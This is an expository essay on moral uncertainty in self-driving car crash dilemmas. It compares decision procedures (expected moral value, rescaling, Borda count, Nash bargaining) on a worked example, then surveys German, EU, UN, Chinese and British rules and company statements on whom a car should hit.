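The simplest procedure is to act on the theory with the highest credence. In the running example, that theory is the least-total-harm rule, so the car hits the cyclist. This procedure doesn't require comparing one theory's values with another's.

But the result depends on how the designer counts theories. Suppose she notices that her favourite theory has two versions, one that uses property damage to break ties and one that ignores it, and gives each a credence of 0.225. Both versions favour "cyclist". But maximin now has the highest credence of any single theory, so the car hits the barrier, even though she is as confident as before that total harm is what matters.

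The procedure also ignores how much is at stake. If a designer had 51% credence in a theory on which hitting a dog is slightly better than scraping a parked van, and 49% in one on which it is far worse, the car would hit the dog.

### Weighing every theory

A designer can take the stakes into account by treating moral theories like possible states of the world. The *expected moral value* of an option *a* is

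EMV(*a*) = Σ *C*(*T*ᵢ) · *V*ᵢ(*a*)

where *C*(*T*ᵢ) is the credence in theory *T*ᵢ and *V*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of the option according to that theory. The car takes the option with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, calls this "maximizing expected choiceworthiness".

Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied the idea to self-driving cars in "Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty", a chapter of the 2017 book *Robot Ethics 2.0*. They consider a programmer who must decide how a car should behave in a crash but is unsure which moral theory is right. They argue that she should weigh the theories by expected moral value, because following only the theory she favours would ignore what is at stake if it is wrong.

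To apply the formula to the running example, the designer needs a score for each option under each theory. One method is to assign 1 to a theory's best option and 0 to its worst, and place the others in proportion. Under the least-total-harm rule, "barrier" is 20 points better than "brake", the worst option, and the full range is 70 points, so "barrier" scores 20/70, or about 0.29.

| Option | Least total harm (0.45) | Maximin (0.35) | Ban (0.20) | Expected moral value |
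|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Barrier | 0.29 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |

The car now hits the barrier. That option is best under maximin and not quite the worst under the least-total-harm rule, and those two scores together outweigh the single top score for "cyclist".

### Comparing value across theories

Scoring every theory from 0 to 1 assumes that the same amount is at stake under each. If the designer doubles the scale for the least-total-harm rule, "cyclist" scores 0.90 and "barrier" 0.61, so the car hits the cyclist again. Increasing that scale by 9% would be enough to produce the same choice. If the designer instead increases only the scale for the ban, by 52%, "brake" becomes the best option. These changes don't affect how each theory ranks the options, and none of the theories provides a way to compare its scale with the others'.

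If we ignore the ban for now and use harm points as the common scale for the two theories that already use them, the expected score is 72 points for "cyclist", 87.5 for "barrier" and 100 for "brake", where lower is better. These scores assume that a point of total harm matters as much as a point of harm to the worst-off person. Someone who accepts maximin doesn't add up harms at all, so she has no reason to accept that assumption.

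Another approach rescales each theory's scores using only their spread. The 0-to-1 method does this by equalising the range. Equalising the standard deviation instead, with each theory's average set at 0, gives 0.13 for "barrier", 0.04 for "cyclist" and −0.18 for "brake", so the car still hits the barrier.

Both methods depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the designer adds the option of not braking at all, which would kill both pedestrians. No one would choose it, since it is worse than "brake" under two of the theories and no better under the ban. Yet adding it makes the car brake, because it widens the ranges and the 0-to-1 method now gives 0.597 for "brake", 0.595 for "barrier" and 0.567 for "cyclist".

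Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which a pointless and cruel grant application changes how a charity compares the serious ones. They suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. This removes the problem here, and the car chooses "barrier" again.

A deeper problem is that rescaling ignores how much is at stake. If two options differ by a single bruise under the least-total-harm rule, rescaling still gives one of them 1 and the other 0, just as it would if lives were at stake. The designer could avoid this by measuring the spread of scores over all the crashes a car might face and using that one scale for every crash. She would then need a list of possible crashes, and someone would have to decide how many trivial ones to include.

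### Giving a prohibition a number

The ban on redirecting harm is especially hard to score. A constraint is supposed to hold however much good breaking it would do, so no finite penalty seems large enough. But an infinite penalty would make the other theories irrelevant. Even with a credence of 0.0001 in the ban, the expected penalty for "cyclist" and "barrier" would be infinite, and the car would brake even if braking killed a hundred people.

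Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a theory that the decision maker thinks almost certainly false determines what she does. This can happen even without infinite values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but who devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. They are undecided whether this is a mistake. They also note that a person nearly certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill for a slightly better result, in case killing is as wrong as others believe. It therefore seems right to give an unlikely prohibition some influence, but how much remains an open question.

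With a finite penalty for redirecting harm and a credence of 0.20 in the ban, the car chooses "cyclist" if the penalty is below 140 harm points and "brake" if it is above 140. It never chooses "barrier".

Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use finite penalties in simulated trolley cases. They deduct 4 points under the deontological theory for pushing someone onto the track, and 1 point under the utilitarian theory for each person harmed. If a designer gave the two theories equal credence and added up the points, the machine would push one person to save six but not to save four. Few deontologists would accept that the choice should depend on whether four or six people are saved.

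The researchers compare two voting systems instead of just adding up the theories' scores. Under "Nash voting", each theory gets the same total number of votes. As a result, raising the stakes under only one theory doesn't change the outcome, and a compromise loses if it is no theory's first choice. The researchers prefer "variance voting", which first adjusts the theories' scores to have the same spread. This avoids both faults, but giving every theory the same spread is still an assumption about how much is at stake under each one.

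A designer who distrusts any penalty can use only the theories' rankings, so the prohibition needs no number. In a Borda count with three options, a theory's best option gets 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0, and tied options share their points. When each theory's points are weighted by its credence, "barrier" gets 1.25 points, "cyclist" 1.0 and "brake" 0.75. However, the count ignores information the other two theories provide, such as that "cyclist" does far better on total harm while "barrier" and "brake" are close together.

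### Bargaining between theories

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested treating moral theories like parties in a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make part of this idea exact with the mathematics of bargaining. Imagine one negotiator for each theory, with bargaining power equal to the credence in it. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the option that maximises

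(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

Here *u*ᵢ is the value theory *i* assigns to the option, *p*ᵢ is the credence in that theory, and *d*ᵢ is the value the theory assigns to the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the talks fail. Rescaling one theory's values multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the choice stays the same and there is no need to compare value across theories.

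The negotiators may also agree on a lottery between options. In the running example they have to, if failure would leave each of them with the worst score in the table. Every option scores 0 under at least one theory, so its product is 0 too. Some lotteries do better, and the best of them gives all three options a chance. But real theories don't negotiate, so no fact determines what would happen if they failed to agree. Three natural assumptions lead to very different behaviour:

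| If the negotiators fail to agree | Chance of "cyclist" | Chance of "barrier" | Chance of "brake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets the worst score under her theory | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| The car follows one theory, drawn at random by credence | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| The car stays in its lane | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, no other lottery would be better under one theory without being worse under another, so the negotiators have nothing to gain from a deal. In the last row, the negotiator for the ban already has her best result and refuses every change. The designer has escaped the problem of comparing values but must now justify a disagreement point, which decides just as much. (The figures rate a lottery by its average score under each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that they don't know how to include theories that treat risk in some other way, such as by looking only at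 the worst possible result.)

Bargaining also gives different answers depending on how many decisions it covers at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, whose credence is split equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. The donation matters much more under utilitarianism, and the killing much more under common-sense morality. If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she gives the money to prevent extinction and lets the two people die, which scores 9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10.

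A car's designer must also choose how many decisions to negotiate over at once. Negotiating over one crash at a time tends to produce lotteries, while negotiating over the whole set of driving rules allows trades, such as a strict ban on mounting the pavement in return for minimising total harm on the road. Negotiating over the whole set seems more sensible, but it would require a list of every decision the car might face. Expected moral value doesn't have this difficulty as long as the decisions are morally independent of each other.

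Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected moral value. They think the best defence of bargaining is that it is less prone to fanaticism, though not immune. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each negotiator receives a share of the decision maker's resources in proportion to credence in the theory it represents. That could work for a care robot dividing its hours between residents, but not for a car about to crash, which has no resources to divide.

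### What people see as a good compromise

Philosophers often defend these procedures by appealing to their own intuitions. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested other people's intuitions about two rules for combining the interests of several groups. One rule adds up the groups' benefits, and the other multiplies them, as in Nash bargaining. They treat the product rule as contractualist because it favours results that every group could agree to.

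Participants imagined that a local health department wanted their views. They saw three proposals, each with a different benefit for three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits. In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The rules part over proposals like these, with the benefits in dollars off a visit:

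| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Even | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The researchers recruited US adults through Mechanical Turk, 102 for each of four conditions. One group saw only numbers. The other three also saw a chart whose areas matched the sum rule, a chart whose volumes matched the product rule, or both charts. When the rules disagreed, participants with charts chose the product rule's proposal in 67–76% of their answers and the sum rule's in 11–18%. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. The area chart should have nudged people towards the sum, so the charts alone are unlikely to explain the preference for the product.

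How far the finding extends is less clear. With equal groups and benefits of only 1, 51 or 101, the rules can strictly disagree only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third 1, and another gives everyone 51. The main scenarios therefore repeat a single trade-off, in which one of the proposals leaves a group with almost nothing. Maximin, like the product rule, favours the even proposal. Moore and colleagues report the same preference when benefits were drawn at random from 1 to 101 and when the product rule disagreed with maximin, and these results make the finding more convincing.

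GPT-4 favoured the product rule even more strongly than people did. But when both rules favoured the same proposal in the main scenarios, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. It did better on the random scenarios. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. A model that fails to choose the proposal both rules favour is probably using neither rule, so its apparent preference for compromise is weak evidence of moral judgement. All these models are also several generations old.

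The product rule doesn't always favour spreading harm. If each person's benefit in the running example is 100 minus the harm, the product is 1,000 million for "cyclist", 900 million for "barrier" and only 400 million for "brake".

Moore and colleagues suggest that their method could also help study how one person weighs several moral theories, since the formulas are the same. But the reasons for using the formulas may differ. An even split between groups seems fair because a group that gets nothing from a health department has a complaint. When a designer gives no weight to maximin, the only people who might be wronged are those in a crash whom maximin would have protected.

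### Where the credences come from

All these procedures start from credences, and it is hard to see what could justify a credence of 0.45 instead of 0.40. In the running example, moving 0.02 of credence from maximin to the least-total-harm rule changes the choice under expected moral value from "barrier" to "cyclist", and no philosopher could claim to know her confidence in maximin that precisely.

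Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, proposes basing the machine's credences on expert opinion, and hopes that people who disagree about morality could still accept a procedure that gives weight to each view. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, use a statistical model that sorts people into classes by the moral preferences their choices reveal. The size of each class can serve as the machine's credence in that outlook. Both methods replace a designer's guess with something other people can check. But the resulting credences mostly reflect how many people accept a theory, and a theory that 45% of people accept doesn't necessarily have a 45% chance of being true.

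A designer might install the least-total-harm rule while unsure whether it is morally right, because a regulator requires it or because other drivers can predict what a vehicle following it will do. Installing the rule therefore doesn't have to mean acting as if she were certain of it, as the common reply that nobody can avoid credences assumes.

A better reply is that credences don't have to be exact to be useful. A designer can try a range of plausible credences and scales and see whether the choice changes. If a car can either kill a motorcyclist or bruise 60 bus passengers, maximin strongly favours the bruises, and on most scales a credence of even 0.35 in maximin would be enough to choose them. In the running example, each of the three options is best for some reasonable set of credences and scales, so the designer would need some other reason to choose between them.

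## What laws, standards and companies require

The law could give the designer that other reason, because a manufacturer can comply with it without knowing which moral theory is true. Since 2017, Germany, the European Union, China, Britain and the United Nations have produced texts that mention unavoidable crashes. These texts put human life first, and several forbid ranking people by traits such as age. They leave much else open, and no clause clearly determines what the car in the running example should do.

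### Germany

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Three of them deal with unavoidable harm:

- Rule 7 gives human life priority over every other interest. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. These depend on the particular situation, so the commission thinks nobody can standardise them or program an answer that is beyond ethical question.
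- Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by personal features, including age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Rule 7 doesn't help in the running example, because every option injures people. The two parts of Rule 9 can conflict. The first part, on programming to reduce the number of injuries, favours "cyclist", which hurts one person where the other options hurt two. The last part seems to protect the cyclist, but that depends on who counts as involved. If only the people in the car are involved, the car may not sacrifice the cyclist or the pedestrians for its passengers, which leaves "barrier". If the pedestrians are involved too, because they are already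 in the car's path, only "cyclist" is ruled out. If everyone who takes part in traffic is involved, the rule protects none of the five. The commission admitted that its members had not fully agreed about dilemmas, and it recommended further study.

The German parliament made part of this binding in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

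1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each one is, and human life has the highest priority.
3. If it must endanger one human life or another, it gives them no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The section omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for people who are not involved, so only the duty to reduce harm applies to the running example. A designer who adds up the harms could claim that choosing "cyclist" satisfies this duty, and one who looks at the worst injury could claim the same for "barrier".

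Read literally, the third condition doesn't apply to the running example, because it is certain that nobody will die. A court would probably reject that defense from a manufacturer whose car spared the younger victim, since no real car could predict with certainty that an injury scored 90 would not be fatal.

### The European Union

An expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. It thought regulating a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash may be impossible. The group said this behaviour could still count as ethical if it results from how the car distributes risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and protecting different road users more equally. It also wanted cars to redress the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. This aim favours "barrier", since the passengers are the best-protected people on the road, but does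 not require that choice.

The binding text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It sets the conditions for approving vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. In an emergency, the system must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and must minimise the risks to its occupants and other road users. The regulation then adds three clauses about whom to protect:

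- If a risk to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics.
- The system may not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to the protection of people inside it.
- The system "should" take the vulnerability of the road users involved into account. (The other two clauses use "shall".)

The first clause closely follows the German act. The second, which has no counterpart there, prohibits one reason for choosing an option but still allows the option. A car may steer into the cyclist because 90 is less than 140, but not because its passengers take priority. An investigator couldn't tell from a single crash which reason determined the car's choice.

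A regulator could distinguish a car that counts everyone equally from one that secretly multiplies its passengers' harm by 1.25 by changing the harm scores in a simulator. Suppose hitting the barrier would give each of the two passengers a harm score of only 40. The total is then 80, so the car that counts everyone equally hits the barrier. The other car calculates a total of 100 and still hits the cyclist.

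The same clause would outlaw any setting above 0.5 on the "ethical knob" that Contissa and colleagues proposed, because those settings put the people inside the car first. Settings from 0.39 to 0.5 would remain lawful, and at any of them the car in the running example would hit the cyclist.

The clause on vulnerability favours the cyclist and the pedestrians but sets no weight for vulnerability, so a rule that gave it a little weight and still selected "cyclist" might comply. The clause may also conflict with the ban on personal characteristics, because a pedestrian of 80 is more vulnerable than one of 20. The regulation lists pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, so the natural reading is that vulnerability depends on how people travel, not on their age.

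On a plain reading, the two binding texts treat the design choices from earlier sections as follows:

| Design choice | German Road Traffic Act | European Commission's regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Letting property damage outweigh a death | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Ranking young pedestrians above old ones when lives are at risk | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Giving passengers more weight than outsiders | Not addressed | Prohibited |
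| Giving outsiders more weight than passengers | Not addressed | Not prohibited |
| Discounting harm to people who broke traffic rules | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Choosing between least total harm and maximin | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Refusing to redirect harm onto someone new | Not addressed | Not addressed |

A choice that a rule does not address may still be unlawful under other law. The German commission points out that a driver in Germany who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, even if a court later excuses the driver because of the pressure of the moment.

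Manufacturers have had little help with these clauses. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains to manufacturers and approval authorities how to apply the regulation, but it gives no guidance under the heading for emergencies, which contains all three clauses.

The regulation's example of an overall safety target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, regardless of who dies. A fleet of 2,000 vehicles that each drove 5,000 hours a year would meet it with about one death a year.

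The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 text in March 2026. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026), the amendment was meant to let manufacturers bring self-parking cars to the mass market. These cars should seldom have to choose between hitting two pedestrians and hitting a cyclist.

### The United Nations

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). It approved two texts because countries check vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

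The forum's approval alone doesn't make either text binding on manufacturers. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The other text takes effect through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating the text and must explain why if it decides not to incorporate it. The law firm Sidley Austin, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

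Under the January 2026 draft, as quoted by Sidley, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and when a collision is unavoidable the system must "aim to mitigate its severity". The final edits before the vote concerned matters such as paragraph numbers, fallback requirements and data recording. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), which summarises these edits, lists no change to the duty to mitigate.

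That duty could support any of the three options, depending on what "severity" means:

- If it means the harm added over everyone, the car should take "cyclist".
- If it means the worst injury to any one person, the car should take "barrier".
- If "its" refers to the collision the car is already heading for, the car should brake as hard as it can and hit the pedestrians more gently.

The third reading fits the grammar best. It also fits the duty not to cause a collision, because steering into the cyclist would create a collision that wasn't going to happen. But an engineer could reply that a car that steers into the cyclist avoids one collision and mitigates another. A November 2026 guidance document, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), covers driving in critical situations, so regulators could settle the matter there without amending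 either regulation.

National rules may also go further than the UN draft. China's representative told the UN working party that China's regulation would build on the draft with more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 also requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is useful for following distances but much less useful for dilemmas. Human drivers have no time to choose in the last second before a crash, so there is no settled view of what a careful one would do. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, but examiners don't test whom a driver would hit either.

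### China

China's science ministry, through a subcommittee on AI ethics, released ethical guidelines for driving automation on 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, 2025). According to Li's *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (2025), they prioritise protecting human life inside and outside the vehicle. When an accident is unavoidable, the system should respect life and look for ways to minimise harm.

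"Minimise harm" is closer to the least-total-harm rule than anything in the German or EU clauses. If the car adds up the harms, it hits the cyclist. But Li's report mentions no method of adding them up, and a defender of maximin could argue that an injury of 90 is more harm than any one person suffers at the barrier.

The guidelines are more distinctive in calling for clear, accessible documentation of the algorithms and models, to protect the public's right to know. A manufacturer that fully followed this advice would have to disclose how its car chooses, even though the guidelines don't specify what it should choose.

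### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June 2026, proposes ten principles. Two bear directly on unavoidable harm:

- Under principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all. They should seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and minimise the potential for harm when safety risks occur.
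- Under principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, particularly the people most at risk in a collision. The examples are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

In the running example, minimising the potential for harm favours "cyclist" if the car adds up the harms. Principle 7 favours "barrier", which spares everyone outside the car. Principle 5, that vehicles should behave predictably, favours braking in lane. The draft does not rank the principles, so the transport secretary would have to weigh them when authorising a vehicle.

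Principle 7 mentions age and disability, which the German commission wanted cars to ignore in a crash. The two positions are compatible if the principle is about ordinary driving. A car can give a child on the pavement more room without valuing the child's life more highly once a crash is unavoidable. But the draft doesn't distinguish between these situations, so a designer could read it as permission to steer away from a child and towards an adult.

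The ban on disproportionate increases in risk may not protect the cyclist, whom a car following the least-total-harm rule would hit every time. The ban covers only increases, presumably compared with human driving, and driverless cars may make cycling much safer overall.

The department cites research by the US driverless taxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles without a driver. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. If human drivers would have injured 100 of each, Waymo's cars would injure 8 pedestrians and 18 cyclists. Cyclists would make up 69% of the injured instead of half, but their risk would still have fallen sharply. A fleet could hit the cyclist in every dilemma and still comply with principle 6, because dilemmas are too rare to cancel this reduction in risk.

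### What the texts leave open

These texts agree on less than they appear to. They put human life before property, so a system should wreck a parked van rather than kill someone. They differ when the choice is between a sprained wrist and a burning warehouse. The EU clause doesn't apply because no life is at stake, but the German commission would have the car prevent the sprain.

The status of animals is also less settled than rule 7 suggests. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the UN regulations define animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs reports that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and that the working party agreed to explore the idea further. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. Defining animals as road users might extend to them duties that now protect people, and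 regulators would then have to state how much priority people have over animals.

The larger gaps are on the questions where the moral rules disagree. The first is whether the number of people harmed should count. The German commission forbids offsetting victims against one another but tolerates programming that reduces injuries, and it is hard to see how a car in the running example could do the second without doing something very like the first. One way to reconcile the two is to allow a general policy that lowers everyone's risk but forbid calculations about identified people. But a car's software is always a general policy and always ends up applying to particular people, so this distinction is hard to apply.

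The EU regulation does not allow a car to put its passengers ahead of people outside it, but leaves open whether passengers should count equally or come second. The Chinese guidelines mention people inside and outside the vehicle together, which suggests that they count equally but does not state it.

Only the German commission's sentence about non-involved people directly addresses redirecting harm, and that sentence can plausibly be read in three ways. A designer who bans steering into bystanders can cite it in support, but could not show that any of the binding texts requires the ban.

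### What companies have said

The best-known company statement came from Christoph von Hugo, a manager responsible for driver assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz. In October 2016 he told the magazine *Car and Driver* that a car which can be sure of saving one person should save the one inside it. Part of his reasoning was that a car has far more control over what happens to its occupants than to anyone else. That reason depends on uncertainty about outcomes, so it doesn't apply when the car knows every outcome.

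After critical headlines, Mercedes's parent company Daimler said he had been misquoted. Its position was that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. The original remark would have ruled out "barrier" in the running example. Daimler's corrected position doesn't rule out any option, because the car still has to hit somebody even if it may not weigh lives.

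Google's engineers were more specific at about the same time. Chris Urmson, who then led the project that became Waymo, said the car tries hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then things that don't move. In the running example, this leads to "barrier". His colleague Andrew Chatham told *The Guardian* in 2016 that the answer to such dilemmas is almost always to slam on the brakes, which leads to "brake". The two statements agree in most real emergencies, because braking hard usually helps everybody, and conflict only when braking isn't enough. Ford's engineers, working with Chris Gerdes, later published principles that also lead to "brake".

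Driverless fleets now carry paying passengers, and Waymo's evidence is about how often its cars crash. In addition to the injury figures, the Department for Transport cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Crash rates matter more to public safety than any answer to a trolley case, but they don't show whom a car would hit when it has a choice.

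The University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* describes software that chooses a response to an unavoidable crash by calculating the severity of injuries and damage. The researchers deliberately left out complex ethical questions, such as how the car should treat the safety of its own occupants. Any such formula still gives weights to different harms, so leaving ethics out mostly means that nobody discusses those weights.

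### Whether to write the rule down

Some people think regulators are right not to regulate dilemmas. The German commission argues that judges assess an emergency afterwards, when they know all the circumstances, and that nobody can turn such judgements into instructions written in advance. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed code but a weaker reason to have no rule, because the car will follow some instruction in any case, and if the law is vague, someone other than lawmakers will write that instruction.

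In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects and violate their human dignity. A law ordering every car to hit one cyclist to spare two passengers might seem to treat the cyclist the same way.

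The comparison is imperfect because the state would have killed the airline passengers itself, whereas a traffic law would regulate private machines that will hurt somebody whatever the law requires. The decision still helps explain why German lawmakers would avoid a rule based on the number of victims.

Any national requirement that goes beyond the international texts could also delay the arrival of driverless cars. The Department for Transport uses this reasoning to reject a safety standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver. Such a delay, like buyers' reluctance, could lead to more deaths than a dilemma rule would prevent. This argument is stronger against long and uncertain approval procedures than against a rule that a manufacturer could implement quickly, such as giving equal weight to passengers and people outside the car.

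Critics say that when the law sets no rule, manufacturers decide a public question privately. A cyclist never agreed to the manufacturer's rule and usually cannot find out what it is. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to favour their customers. The EU regulation prohibits the most obvious form of favouritism, but an authority could enforce it only by inspecting the software's weights or testing for them.

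Crash records would show little about how a car chose between outcomes. Under the European Commission's regulation, a vehicle must record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, whether it detected a collision, and certain lane changes, along with the reason for each event "as appropriate". An investigator could establish that the car left its lane and hit the cyclist, but the required data do not include the options the car rejected or the scores it gave them.

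Organ allocation shows that lawmakers can decide in advance who should come first when not everyone can be saved. German transplant law requires doctors to allocate organs according to medical criteria, in particular urgency and the prospect of success. Those criteria often conflict, and committees publish detailed rules for balancing them. Organ allocation does differ from a car crash, because organs are scarce every day and a patient can challenge a decision before it is too late.

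Public consultation has not yet filled the gap. Before drafting its principles, Britain's government asked for evidence and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The Department for Transport counted nine insurers and seven vehicle developers or manufacturers among these, but no disability groups or academic bodies. A few respondents wanted more democratic scrutiny of how the government would apply the principles. Others suggested that vehicles should make transparent, risk-based decisions, and the government replied that explainability belongs elsewhere in the regulations.

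Regulators could also require manufacturers to disclose how their cars choose, without prescribing the choice. The UN texts already oblige a manufacturer to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its system is free from unreasonable risk. An authority could ask the manufacturer to include the car's choices in a published set of simulated dilemmas, with the harm scores varied in steps. Testing the running example with passenger injury scores of 70, 60, 50 and 40 would show roughly where the car switches from hitting the cyclist to hitting the barrier, and so how it weighs passengers against cyclists.

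A simulator test would work even for cars that have no written rule, because it does not require inspecting the AI model. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that systems in which a single model does the whole driving task are hard to inspect, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, is to identify such problems first and then consider amending the regulations. A manufacturer could train its model to behave well on the published test cases, so the authority would also need some unpublished ones.

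Companies would probably resist disclosure. After the reaction to Mercedes in 2016, few managers would want to publish a table showing when their car would hit a cyclist. An authority could not learn from the disclosed figures which switching point is right, but it could check whether a company complies with the EU's ban on putting passengers first. At present, nobody outside the company can check this, because the ban concerns motives they cannot see. On balance, regulators have good reasons not to fix the exact weights yet, since they could not defend one figure over another, but those reasons do not justify letting manufacturers keep their own figures private.

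## What changes when outcomes are only probable

A simulated test can specify what injuries each person will suffer, but a car on the road has only estimates. In the running example, the cyclist might hear the tyres and get out of the way. Suppose that steering towards the cyclist has a 70% chance of causing the harm of 90 and a 30% chance of causing no harm. The outcomes of the other two options are unchanged. Some rules now select a different option, and others split into versions that select different options from each other.

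### The standard model of risk

The expected-utility formula that Keeling uses needs a list of possible worlds, exactly one of which is the actual world. Here there are two: ω₁, in which the cyclist would not get clear, and ω₂, in which the cyclist would. The car's credences in them are 0.7 and 0.3. If utility is simply total harm with a minus sign, the car should take the option with the smallest expected total:

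| Option | Total harm in ω₁ | Total harm in ω₂ | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Cyclist | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| Barrier | 140 | 140 | 140 |

If the car were sure of ω₁, the figure for "cyclist" would be 90 again, and the last column would match the totals for known outcomes.

Utility can include more than total harm. Since Keeling's outcomes include the kind of action, a designer can also count a killing as worse than a death the car allowed.

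### Whether known outcomes mislead

Some philosophers think cases with known outcomes are a bad place to start. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian.

Nyholm and Smids describe a trolley-like case in which a self-driving car must either collide with an oncoming truck or swerve towards a pedestrian, and they list what the car doesn't know. It cannot tell what the truck is carrying or, therefore, how heavy it is. The truck driver might steer back, or brake half a second before the impact. The road may be more slippery than the sensors suggest. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are drunk, and the pedestrian might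 step aside. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". Davnall (2019) points out in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* that even their description of the case soon changes to what is "likely" and "most likely" to happen.

Nyholm and Smids also see two differences unrelated to probability. In a trolley case, one person decides on the spot, while groups of people program cars in advance. Trolley cases also leave out legal and moral responsibility, which a manufacturer cannot ignore.

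Goodall made a similar objection about uncertainty in the same year, according to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023). The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that the dilemmas could arise at all. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice could probably avoid the crash, and a car going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose a victim. Davnall argues that if the brakes work and somebody is within stopping distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

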